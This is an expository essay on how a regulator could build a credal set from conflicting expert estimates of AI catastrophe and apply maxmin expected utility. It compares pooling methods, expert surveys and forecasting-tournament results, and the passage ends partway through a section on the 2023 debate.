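# Building a set of probabilities from conflicting expert estimates of AI catastrophe

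## Sets of probabilities and the precautionary decision

People who study whether artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, give probabilities ranging from below one in a million to above one in two. Karger et al. (2023), in *Forecasting existential risks*, gave 169 forecasters incentives to persuade one another over several months, but their beliefs barely converged, and they disagreed most about AI. People who offer numbers also don't always trust them. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the risk at 10% to 20%, but according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), he also says that anyone who gives such a figure is making a wild guess.

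Regulators have to act in the meantime. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) notes that the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models on June 12, 2026. It also reports a survey in which the median expert gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU will restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A regulator considering such a restriction can estimate its cost in delayed products and lost revenue reasonably well. The benefit depends on how likely the catastrophe is without the restriction, and the regulator's advisers may disagree about that probability by a factor of half a million or more.

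In one approach from decision theory, the regulator uses a set of probabilities, called a *credal set*, instead of a single probability. She ranks her options by the lowest expected utility each has over the set, a rule called *maxmin expected utility*. To apply the rule, somebody must first build the set from the conflicting estimates. There are several ways to do that, and they can lead to opposite advice.

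### Credal sets and the Ellsberg urns

A credal set, a term from the philosopher Isaac Levi, is a set of probability assignments that a person uses in place of a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have a precise opinion about everything, and whose opinions together make up the person's state of belief. If the members' probabilities for some event run from 0.1% to 3%, the person believes only that the event is between 0.1% and 3% likely. For one event the set is usually an interval like this, and its highest value, here 3%, is its *upper endpoint*.

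The classic case for refusing to name a single probability is a thought experiment from Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). Two urns hold 100 balls each, and every ball is red or black. One urn holds exactly 50 of each colour, and the subject knows nothing about the mix in the other. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a chosen urn has a chosen colour. People typically do not care which colour they bet on, but for either colour they would rather draw from the urn with the known mix.

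No single probability fits these choices. Let q be the subject's probability of drawing black from the unknown urn. If she prefers the known urn when betting on black, q must be below 1/2. If she also prefers the known urn when betting on red, 1 − q must be below 1/2, so q must be above 1/2.

Another of Ellsberg's examples, with a single urn, shows more exactly what goes wrong for the orthodox theory. The urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The second choice differs from the first only in that yellow wins $100 under either bet. Under the "sure-thing principle" of Leonard Savage, a statistician whose axioms are a standard justification for single probabilities, a payment common to both options should make no difference. When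 Ellsberg last tested him, Savage himself was among the people who wanted to violate the principle here even after thinking it over.

Ellsberg's explanation was that people respond to the quality of their information as well as to how likely an outcome seems. He called poor information *ambiguity*, and expected it where evidence is scanty, unreliable or conflicting, or where people's expectations differ widely. Estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe differ so widely that the risk is extremely ambiguous by this last test.

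The same point applies to more serious decisions than bets on urns. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, imagines a doctor who gives each of two patients a 2/3 chance of having a disease that calls for invasive treatment. One patient's tests all support that figure, but the other's contradict each other, so 2/3 is only a best guess. If single probabilities are all that count, the doctor must recommend the same treatment to both. Hill thinks it would be reasonable to be more cautious with the patient whose tests conflict. Levi's own reason was that some evidence is too weak to support any particular number, so choosing one would be "unwarranted and arbitrary" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*).

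Al-Najjar and Weinstein, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, explain the urn choices differently. They think subjects suspect that the unknown urn may be rigged, because in ordinary life a stranger who offers a bet probably knows something they don't. That suspicion can produce Ellsberg's pattern even in someone with precise probabilities. Some experiments also find the pattern less often than textbooks suggest. These are good reasons not to treat the choices as proof that sets of probabilities are rational. They weaken the example of Hill's doctor less, since nobody is trying to trick the doctor.

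For a regulator, a more important difference between the urns and AI is how the credal set is determined. The description of the urn with 90 balls supplies the set, so everyone who has read it can agree that the probability of black lies between 0 and 2/3. Nothing comparable bounds the probability of an AI catastrophe, so the regulator has to decide for herself how the experts' estimates determine a set.

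### Maxmin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986) gave the rule its standard form in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that became a journal article in 1989. Under this rule, the decision-maker computes each option's expected utility under every probability in the set, then chooses the option whose lowest result is highest. Suppose the subject's probabilities for black in Ellsberg's unknown urn run from 0 to 1, and she values money linearly. Bets on black and red from that urn each have a lowest expected value of $0, while a bet on either colour from the known urn is worth $50, so she prefers the known urn, as Ellsberg described. A subject who finds extreme mixes implausible, and whose set runs only from 0.4 to 0.6, has the same preference but values the ambiguous bets at $40.

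Gilboa and Schmeidler also worked out which preferences the rule represents. Several of their axioms are standard (preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and an option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall). The other two set the theory apart:

- *Certainty-independence.* If a person prefers one option to another, she still does after mixing both, in the same proportion, with an option whose prospects are the same in every state of the world. Orthodox theory requires this for mixtures with any option at all.
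- *Uncertainty aversion.* If two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

Both axioms allow hedging. Someone who tosses a fair coin to decide whether to bet on black or on red from the unknown urn has a 50% chance of winning whatever the urn contains, so the mixture can be better than either bet. The theorem is that preferences satisfy the axioms exactly when they follow maxmin for some closed and convex set of probabilities, where "convex" means the set contains every weighted average of its members. Unless the person is indifferent between all options, her preferences determine the set uniquely.

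The theorem is a strong result, but it doesn't help a regulator build her set. It starts from a person's preferences and recovers the set of probabilities she already acts on. A regulator whose set runs from 0.1% to 3% and a colleague whose set runs from 0.1% to 25% both satisfy all the axioms.

The width of the set therefore has to reflect all of a decision maker's caution. Ellsberg thought that many cautious people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates indicate, which is a fairly mild form of caution. Maxmin looks more extreme because it evaluates each option using the least favourable probability in the set. But how bad that probability is depends on which experts' estimates the set includes, so a regulator who wants Ellsberg's milder caution can use a narrower set.

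### The break-even probability of a precaution

A simple decision is enough to compare ways of building the set. A catastrophe has probability p and would cause a loss L. A precaution costs c for certain and removes a share r of the risk, so that a probability of (1 − r)p remains. With everything in the same units of utility:

- expected utility without the precaution: −pL
- expected utility with the precaution: −c − (1 − r)pL

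The precaution saves rpL in expectation and costs c. For someone with the single probability p, it is worth its cost exactly when

p > c/(rL) = t,

and t is the *break-even probability*. If the loss is 1,000 units and the precaution halves the risk, a precaution that costs 5 units breaks even at 5/(0.5 × 1,000), or 1%.

If a credal set with upper endpoint u replaces the single probability p, both options have their lowest expected utility at u, because a higher probability of catastrophe never raises the expected utility of either one. (If the precaution removes the whole risk, its expected utility is −c at every probability, including u.) The lowest expected utility is −uL without the precaution and −c − (1 − r)uL with it, so maxmin recommends the precaution exactly when u > t.

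The lower endpoint has dropped out, along with everything in between. A regulator whose set runs from 0.0001% to 3% and one whose set runs from 2.9% to 3% will always make the same choice here, even though the latter is nearly certain of the probability and the former hardly knows anything about it. Both act like an ordinary maximiser of expected utility who is convinced that the risk is 3%. So in this decision every dispute about how to build the set, however technical it looks, is a dispute about its upper endpoint. An optimistic expert can affect the outcome only if the method of construction lets a low estimate pull that endpoint down. (Some other decision rules do use the lower endpoint.)

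The result holds only if r is known and positive. If some experts think that a restriction would raise the risk by letting a less careful developer take the lead, then r is uncertain too and may be negative. When the regulator's set combines every value of p with every value of r, the precaution has a worse worst case than doing nothing. Maxmin chooses the option with the better worst case, so it rejects the precaution at any cost above zero. Holding r and L fixed sets this problem aside, so that only the probability is in dispute.

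### An illustrative panel of five experts

The worked examples use five invented experts, who put the probability of catastrophe at 0.0001%, 0.1%, 0.4%, 3% and 25%. They all answer the same question about the same event over the same period, which real respondents often do not.

The experts are fictitious, but published estimates are at or near each of the five levels. In the 2022 tournament that Karger et al. describe, one in a million was roughly the 5th percentile of the non-zero answers on extinction from AI by 2100. The median was 0.38% among superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) and 3% among AI experts. In the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, from February 2026, the median among 59 respondents was 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The remaining level, 0.1%, is close to the Forecasting Research Institute's expert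 median of 0.08% for an AI catastrophe by 2030 if progress is slow.

Break-even probabilities of 1%, 5% and 10% represent cheap, moderately priced and expensive precautions, respectively. The costs below again assume a loss of 1,000 units and a precaution that halves the risk.

| Cost of the precaution | Break-even probability t | Experts whose own estimate exceeds t |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | two (3% and 25%) |
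| 25 | 5% | one (25%) |
| 50 | 10% | one (25%) |

If each expert decided alone by expected utility, a majority would reject the precaution in every row. A credal set that spans all five estimates has an upper endpoint of 25%, and maxmin recommends the precaution in every row. Leaving out the lowest estimate doesn't change these recommendations, but leaving out the highest lowers the upper endpoint to 3%, and maxmin then recommends the precaution only at t = 1%.

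How the set is built matters less when the precaution is very cheap or very expensive. If t is below 0.0001%, all five experts would take the precaution on their own estimates. If t is above 25%, none of them would, and a regulator using maxmin would take it only if the regulator's set includes a probability above the panel's highest estimate.

### Pooling the estimates into one number

A precise Bayesian, who holds that rational beliefs always take the form of single probabilities, will think all this unnecessary. On this view, the regulator can merge the five estimates into one, compare the result with t, and decide. Hill rejects the Bayesian view but grants that it is attractive for public policy because it keeps beliefs apart from values, so that experts can supply the facts and policy makers the values.

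Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, argues that credal sets are irrational. He uses a variant of the Dutch book argument, which tests a person's beliefs with a series of bets, to conclude that perfectly rational agents always have precise probabilities. Two bets on the same event can illustrate the difficulty. One loses $10 if the event happens and wins $15 if it does not, and the other has the payoffs reversed, so together they guarantee $5. With a credal set from 10% to 80%, their lowest expected values are −$5 and −$7.50. A maxmin agent who considers each bet in isolation refuses both and gives up a sure gain. One who looks ahead can avoid this, because once she holds either bet, adding the other secures the $5. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defend maxmin against Elga, and Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, argue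 that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. The difficulty concerns sequences of decisions, and the regulator's choice of precaution is a single decision.

The proposal to pool is the more practical challenge. Ellsberg had already described the basic method, which is to give each rival probability distribution a weight and combine them into a composite. But the regulator then has to choose both the weights and a formula. Suppose she weights the five experts equally. *Linear pooling* averages their probabilities and gives 5.7%. *Logarithmic pooling*, for a yes-or-no event, averages their log-odds, the logarithms of p/(1 − p), and converts the average back into a probability. It gives 0.21%, lower by a factor of 27. At both t = 1% and t = 5%, she would take the precaution if she pooled linearly and refuse it if she pooled logarithmically, even though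 the estimates and weights are the same.

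## What surveys of experts report

Unlike the five invented experts, published surveys differ in the event and period they cover and in the kind of people who answer. A regulator therefore has to work out what a survey result is a probability of before she puts it into a credal set.

### AI researchers in 2023

The most cited figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the group's October 2023 survey. They wrote to around 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 (about 15%) took part.

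Each respondent received one of three extinction questions at random. 1,321 people answered the most general version, estimating the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. The median was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%.

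Another 655 people considered only the next 100 years, and their median was also 5%. The remaining 661 considered one particular cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and their median was 10%. The narrower event can't be more likely, since any extinction caused by losing control of AI is also caused by AI advances. But the answers to the general and narrower questions were more alike than their medians. People answer in round numbers, and 47% gave at least 10% on the general wording, compared with 51% on the narrower one, which is enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

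Changing the question format affected the mean more. Nearly all respondents also divided 100% among five possible long-run outcomes of human-level AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming somebody builds it. The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was 9%. A regulator who pools linearly and faces a break-even probability of 10% would refuse the precaution based on this mean but take it based on the other, though both come from the same population of researchers.

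Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how the survey frames its questions. Other critics suspected that worried researchers were more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that suspicion well by noting that the invitation did not mention risk, and that respondents who had given the subject little or no thought had the same 5% median as respondents overall. Those who had thought about it a lot had a median of 9%, but this doesn't show that reflection raises the estimate. Grace and colleagues, who found a similar pattern in their data, point out that people may think more about AI because they are already concerned.

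AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in July 2025 that they should be out soon, in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). Kauk was still using the 2023 answers in November 2026. The 5% median is best read as a record of opinion in 2023, because those answers are now outdated in some respects. The respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, but OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 (Klainerman, 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*).

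### Surveys from late 2025 to 2026

In late 2025, MIT FutureTech and the MIT AI Risk Initiative asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. In three rounds of the Delphi method, the experts answered anonymously, read one another's reasoning and revised their answers. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that the study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. MIT Sloan explains that the experts considered each risk under two scenarios, the current path and one with cost-effective mitigation. On the current path, they gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The highest figure was 21.5%, for dangerous AI capabilities, according to a chart in Axios. With mitigation, every figure fell, but five stayed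 above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%.

These are probabilities for separate risks, and it isn't clear how to combine them. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe must be at least 21.5%. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.9^18, or 85%. They aren't independent (a single cyberattack could count under several headings), so the combined chance could be almost anywhere between those two figures.

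The February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders has the highest median of any expert survey here, at 25%. The leaders estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range from 5% to 95%. The question did not mention AI, so the answers cover all causes, including nuclear war and pandemics. Respondents disagreed about what disempowerment means. One put the probability of extinction below 10% and saw a significant additional chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad.

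Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists. They answered separately for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities:

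| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

To use these figures, a regulator needs a probability for each scenario. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, a 25% chance of rapid progress would make the risk by 2100 about 4%, and a 75% chance would make it about 8%. The panel's previous round gives some reason to lean towards the higher figure. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert in that round expected AI to complete software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% success by the end of 2026. A preview of an Anthropic model had already reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the round closed.

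Another survey drew press coverage in November 2026, and more than half of the AI researchers in it favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). This policy judgment combines beliefs about the risk with views about the downsides of slowing down. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both favour slowing down, so the result doesn't provide a probability to include in a credal set.

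### What laboratory researchers said in September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. He said many colleagues privately feared that superhuman AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade", Common Dreams reported. Other researchers backed him, some with numerical estimates. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at 10% or more, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post and therefore a weaker source, describes a senior safety researcher at a leading AI company who put that chance at more than one in ten within ten years. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful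 risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon but gave no figure, according to Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

Axios collected other public estimates the same week. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, Elon Musk at about 20%, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, considers any number a wild guess but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Klainerman, a mathematician, calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible.

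Many of these statements are hard to use with maxmin if taken literally. Nanda's "at least 10%" is a lower bound, but the rule depends on the upper endpoint. A regulator who enters 10% for him has chosen the lowest number compatible with what he said. LeCun's comparison gives an upper bound, but only relative to the probability of nuclear war, which is also uncertain.

The speakers also chose to speak out. A researcher who thinks the risk is one in a million has no reason to resign over it, and journalists have little reason to report her view. The September statements are good evidence that some people who build these systems are worried, but they don't reliably indicate how common the worry is or what the average estimate is inside the laboratories.

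### Language models as respondents

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 question in its general wording, repeating each query five times. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23.0 for the researchers. More expensive models gave higher answers, from about 7% for a typical model at the lowest prices to about 13% at the highest.

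This agreement among the models is weaker evidence than the same agreement among 241 experts would be. In 18% of their explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources, and Kauk thinks their answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, modified by alignment training. If so, a regulator who adds the models' answers to the published estimates counts those estimates twice.

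Adding the models' answers would not change a set that spans all the answers, because they lie well inside the researchers' range. It would have more effect on a method that depends on how many respondents give each answer. The median of the five invented experts is 0.4%, but adding 241 models would raise it to about 10%, and a developer could shift it further by releasing more models. If models were to count at all, one entry for the whole group would be more reasonable than 241.

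The argument for giving models that entry is that their answers may reflect information about their own capabilities that isn't in the published estimates. More expensive models give higher answers, which fits this idea but doesn't establish it, since price is only a rough proxy for capability. Kauk proposes a useful test, which is to train a model without the published estimates and see whether its answer stays the same. Until somebody runs it, models' answers are better treated as a summary of the debate than as separate estimates.

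### Why the numbers do not fit in one set

The main surveys differ in almost every respect that matters to a regulator. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, used wording so close to the 2023 question that their survey belongs with them. They surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote, and asked people to assume that AI companies "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention".

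| Survey | Event | By | Condition | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, general wording | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | No limit | None | Median 5% |
| Delphi study | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage | 2030 | Current path | 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks |
| AI safety leaders | Extinction or disempowerment from any cause | 2100 | None | Median 25% |
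| Kestin and Soares | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | No limit | Companies unimpeded | Median between 40% and 60% before the talk |
| Forecasting Research Institute | More than 10% of people die because of AI | 2100 | Slow or rapid progress | Median 2% or 10% |

Suppose the regulator ignores the differences and takes the lowest and highest expert figures in the table, leaving out the Harvard audience. Her set then runs from 2% to 25%. The upper endpoint, which determines the maxmin recommendation, comes from the only question that did not mention AI.

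*Event.* The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave very different probabilities for different definitions of catastrophe, even though the respondents were the same. Its median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. For the death of over a tenth of humanity by the same year, the figures were 1% and 5%. The loss also depends on the event, and the break-even probability depends on the loss. The moderately priced precaution breaks even at 5% only because the loss is 1,000 units. If a catastrophe that only just meets the Delphi definition were a tenth as bad, the same precaution would break even at 50%. In that case, comparing the Delphi study's 21.5% with the 5% threshold would wrongly favor the precaution, because 21.5% is below the correct threshold of 50%.

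*Horizon.* The panel's answers imply that annual risk changes over time. In the rapid scenario it is roughly 0.2% until 2050 and about half that afterwards, while in the slow scenario it first rises and later falls. One could convert estimates between periods by assuming a constant annual risk, which would turn a 10% chance within ten years into about 54% by 2100, but that assumption doesn't match the panel's answers.

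The p in the break-even formula is the probability of catastrophe if the regulator does not take the precaution. Most surveys ask for the overall probability, which respondents may lower because they expect governments to act. Some of the institute's forecasters said that warning events would trigger protective mandates before an AI catastrophe could kill a tenth of the population. An expert might put the risk at 8% without a restriction and 4% with it, and be 80% sure that the restriction will come. Her unconditional estimate would be 4.8%, which is low mainly because she expects the restriction. A regulator whose break-even probability is 5% would read this as a reason not to act, but the figure to compare with 5% is her 8% estimate of the risk without a restriction.

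*Selection.* Kestin and Soares found a median in the 40–60% range before the talk and in the 60–80% range afterwards. The median before the talk was about ten times the AI researchers' median on nearly the same question. Some of that gap must come from who chose to attend, some from the "unimpeded" clause and some from two and a half years of progress in AI, but the data don't show how much each contributed. Most attendees at the summit used for the safety leaders' survey had already decided that these risks were worth devoting a career to. Selection can also lower an estimate. Kestin and Soares suggest that AI researchers may understate the dangers of the field they chose to enter.

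### What a common event definition would require

A regulator who wanted comparable answers would have to commission them, using a question that specifies the harm, AI's role in causing it, the deadline and the policy in force. She might ask, "If governments add no restrictions on AI releases to those in force today, what is the probability that, by the end of 2050, more than 10% of the people then alive die within five years because of what AI systems do or what people do with them?"

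Even under this definition, two careful experts may disagree about whether AI caused the deaths from a pathogen that a terrorist group made with a chatbot's help but could probably have made anyway. The definition also leaves out a permanent loss of human control without mass death, which many of the safety leaders had in mind. That outcome needs a separate question, with its own loss and break-even probability.

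Answers in existing surveys can sometimes serve as upper bounds for a different event or date. Extinction is one way for "extinction or disempowerment" to come true, so a person's probability for the broader event is an upper bound on her probability for extinction alone. Her figure for 2100 is also an upper bound on her figure for 2050. These bounds are safe under maxmin in that they never understate the upper endpoint, but they may overstate it greatly. They are valid only if both estimates assume the same conditions, so an estimate that assumes future regulation doesn't bound one made without that assumption.

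### Whether to use the numbers at all

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the regulator should set all these figures aside. Insurers can base a probability on past accidents, and astronomers can base one on a physical model of asteroid orbits. Human extinction from AI has no past cases and no accepted model, so estimates of its probability rest on personal judgment.

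Forecasters' skill at estimating very rare events is extremely hard to measure, which makes it hard to trust that judgment. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters whose true probability is 0.1%. Most likely none of them happens. But there would be a 37% chance of that even if her estimates were right, so the record is only weak evidence that she overestimated the risk tenfold. Narayanan and Kapoor also object on political grounds that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable citizens can reject, and that officials can't explain a burdensome restriction by pointing to somebody's hunch. They prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates.

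AI Impacts replies that policy makers have to guess about the future in any case. This is correct, because a regulator who refuses a precaution with a break-even probability of 1% is acting as if the risk were lower than that, whether or not she writes a number down. A defender of credal sets can go further and argue that Narayanan and Kapoor's objection supports sets, since unreliable estimates are a reason not to pick one of them, and a set from 0.0001% to 25% doesn't pick one.

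This reply seems right about how to describe beliefs, but it mostly fails as a reply about how to decide, because maxmin treats that set just like a single probability of 25%. If 25% is too unreliable to be her single probability, it is hard to see how it could be reliable enough to be her upper endpoint. The political objection also applies again, since a company that loses revenue to the restriction can ask why the endpoint is 25% and not 3%.

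A wide set also handles bias badly. It can represent estimates scattered around the truth, but Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that estimates of AI risk are systematically too high. If they are right, consulting more forecasters won't correct the upper endpoint, because new estimates can only raise it or leave it unchanged.

Dropping the estimates and admitting complete ignorance doesn't help either, because the set of probabilities then runs from 0% to 100%. If the loss is 1,000 units and a precaution halves the risk, someone using maxmin would pay up to 500 units for it, which is the precaution's expected saving when catastrophe is certain.

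Narayanan and Kapoor's own proposal also has a drawback. If "a wide range of risk estimates" includes the lowest estimate from the five invented experts, a precaution that halves the risk passes their test only if it costs less than 0.0005 units or has other benefits. Security standards that also prevent ordinary cybercrime might pass. A ban on releasing a model probably would not, and to decide on one, the regulator still needs some view about which of the high estimates to believe.

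## What forecasting tournaments and structured debates found

The Forecasting Research Institute has tested two ways a regulator might narrow her credal set, and so far neither has narrowed it much. If experts disagree about AI because they have heard different arguments, she could bring them together and wait for their estimates to converge. She could also rely on some of the experts if they turn out to be better forecasters than the rest.

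### How the 2022 tournament worked

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Karger et al. report forecasts from 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. Karger describes the procedure in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants also had to explain their forecasts, and they wrote more than five million words.

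Nobody can pay a forecaster for being right about human extinction, so the organisers rewarded two other things. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. Participants could also earn money by predicting what other participants would forecast, a method called reciprocal scoring. Some evidence suggests that this method makes people careful. In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues randomly assigned forecasters to different incentives. They found that forecasters who predicted one another's forecasts were as accurate as those whose reward depended on real outcomes, and that both groups were more accurate than a control group. That experiment needed questions with known answers, so it can't show that the method works for events in 2100.

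By the end, the median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, down from 6% at the start. The median superforecaster's estimate fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', compared with twelve times before. Karger thinks there wasn't much convergence.

Even so, the change could reverse a regulator's decision. If she took the AI experts' median as her upper endpoint, under maxmin she would adopt a precaution with a break-even probability of 5% before the debate and reject it afterwards. She shouldn't put much trust in that reversal. Karger warns that the participants' forecasts were not independent and that news during those months may have changed them. Dropout may also have contributed. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing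 "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, 51% of the experts left early, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If the more worried experts were more likely to leave, the median could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

The experts gave higher estimates for risks that have no historical record to suggest a base rate. For extinction from asteroids, solar flares and other natural causes, which do have such a record, both groups answered about 0.004%. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, so some of the disagreement about AI is probably a broader disagreement about how fragile the world is.

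The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. This doesn't necessarily support the lower estimates, because people often assume that others think as they do, and most answers on extinction were low. If a typical answer is 1%, someone who answers 0.1% and expects everyone to agree will miss it by less than a percentage point, while someone who answers 40% and expects the same will miss by 39. If errors are measured in percentage points, the low estimators would seem better at predicting others even if neither group had any special insight into other people.

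### The spread inside each group

The medians hide most of the disagreement. They also make it look smallest at the longest horizon:

| Extinction from AI by | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |

The differences within the groups are far larger. The highest superforecaster answer for 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one, and six superforecasters answered exactly zero. Two of the 29 AI experts gave answers far below the rest, which were spread fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty.

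The AI experts' answers for 2030 were spread even more widely, over about ten orders of magnitude, probably because they disagreed about timing. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2060 can give similar answers for the whole century, but not for the years up to 2030.

Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published percentiles for all 163 answers on AI extinction by 2100, and they are easy to misread. Leaving out the seven zeros, he gives a 5th percentile of 0.00000121% and a 95th percentile of 0.593%. These are risks *per year*. Participants had estimated the risk for the whole period, and Grilo converted each answer by assuming the same risk in each of the 78 years from 2023 to 2100. If a is the annual risk, the risk for the whole period is

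1 − (1 − a)^78,

which turns his percentiles back into about 0.000094%, or just under one in a million, and 37%. The median becomes 1%.

A regulator who mistook the annual figure for the risk by 2100 would use an upper endpoint of about 0.6% and reject even a precaution that breaks even at a 1% risk. With the correct figure of 37%, maxmin recommends a precaution that breaks even at 10%. An endpoint read off the institute's plots could also be too low, because the plots omit the highest answers. The institute explained in a reply on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* that it had cut the axis off slightly above the 95th percentile.

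The spread of answers also means that the choice between superforecasters and AI experts matters only if the regulator has already decided to leave out the extremes. At least one superforecaster put extinction from AI by 2030 at 10%, and a consistent forecaster can't give a lower figure for 2100. The highest superforecaster answer for 2100 was well above 10%, because it was about 100 billion times another answer that was itself at least one in 100 billion. A regulator whose credal set spans all the superforecasters would therefore take the precaution at break-even probabilities of 1%, 5% and 10%, and so would one whose set spans all the AI experts. If she uses medians instead, her endpoint is 0.38% for superforecasters or 3% for AI experts, and her choice of group determines whether she takes the precaution that breaks even at 1%.

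Matt Clancy met the same difficulty in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which weighs the benefits of faster science against the dangers of new technology. His results depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used. Karger recommends running such a calculation with each group's forecasts and treating any conclusion that changes as uncertain. He also warns against assuming that the truth lies between the two groups' forecasts, since both could be too high or both too low. The most worried experts may have been too busy to take part, and three superforecasters told him they declined because they thought the experts were wrong.

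### The 2023 debate between sceptics and concerned experts

Some participants blamed the tournament's format for the failure to agree. In comments on the institute's announcement, they described working in teams of a dozen mostly anonymous people and waiting more than a week for feedback. One said they had forgotten the subject by the time the feedback arrived. Other critics suspected that many participants had never encountered the main arguments for AI risk.

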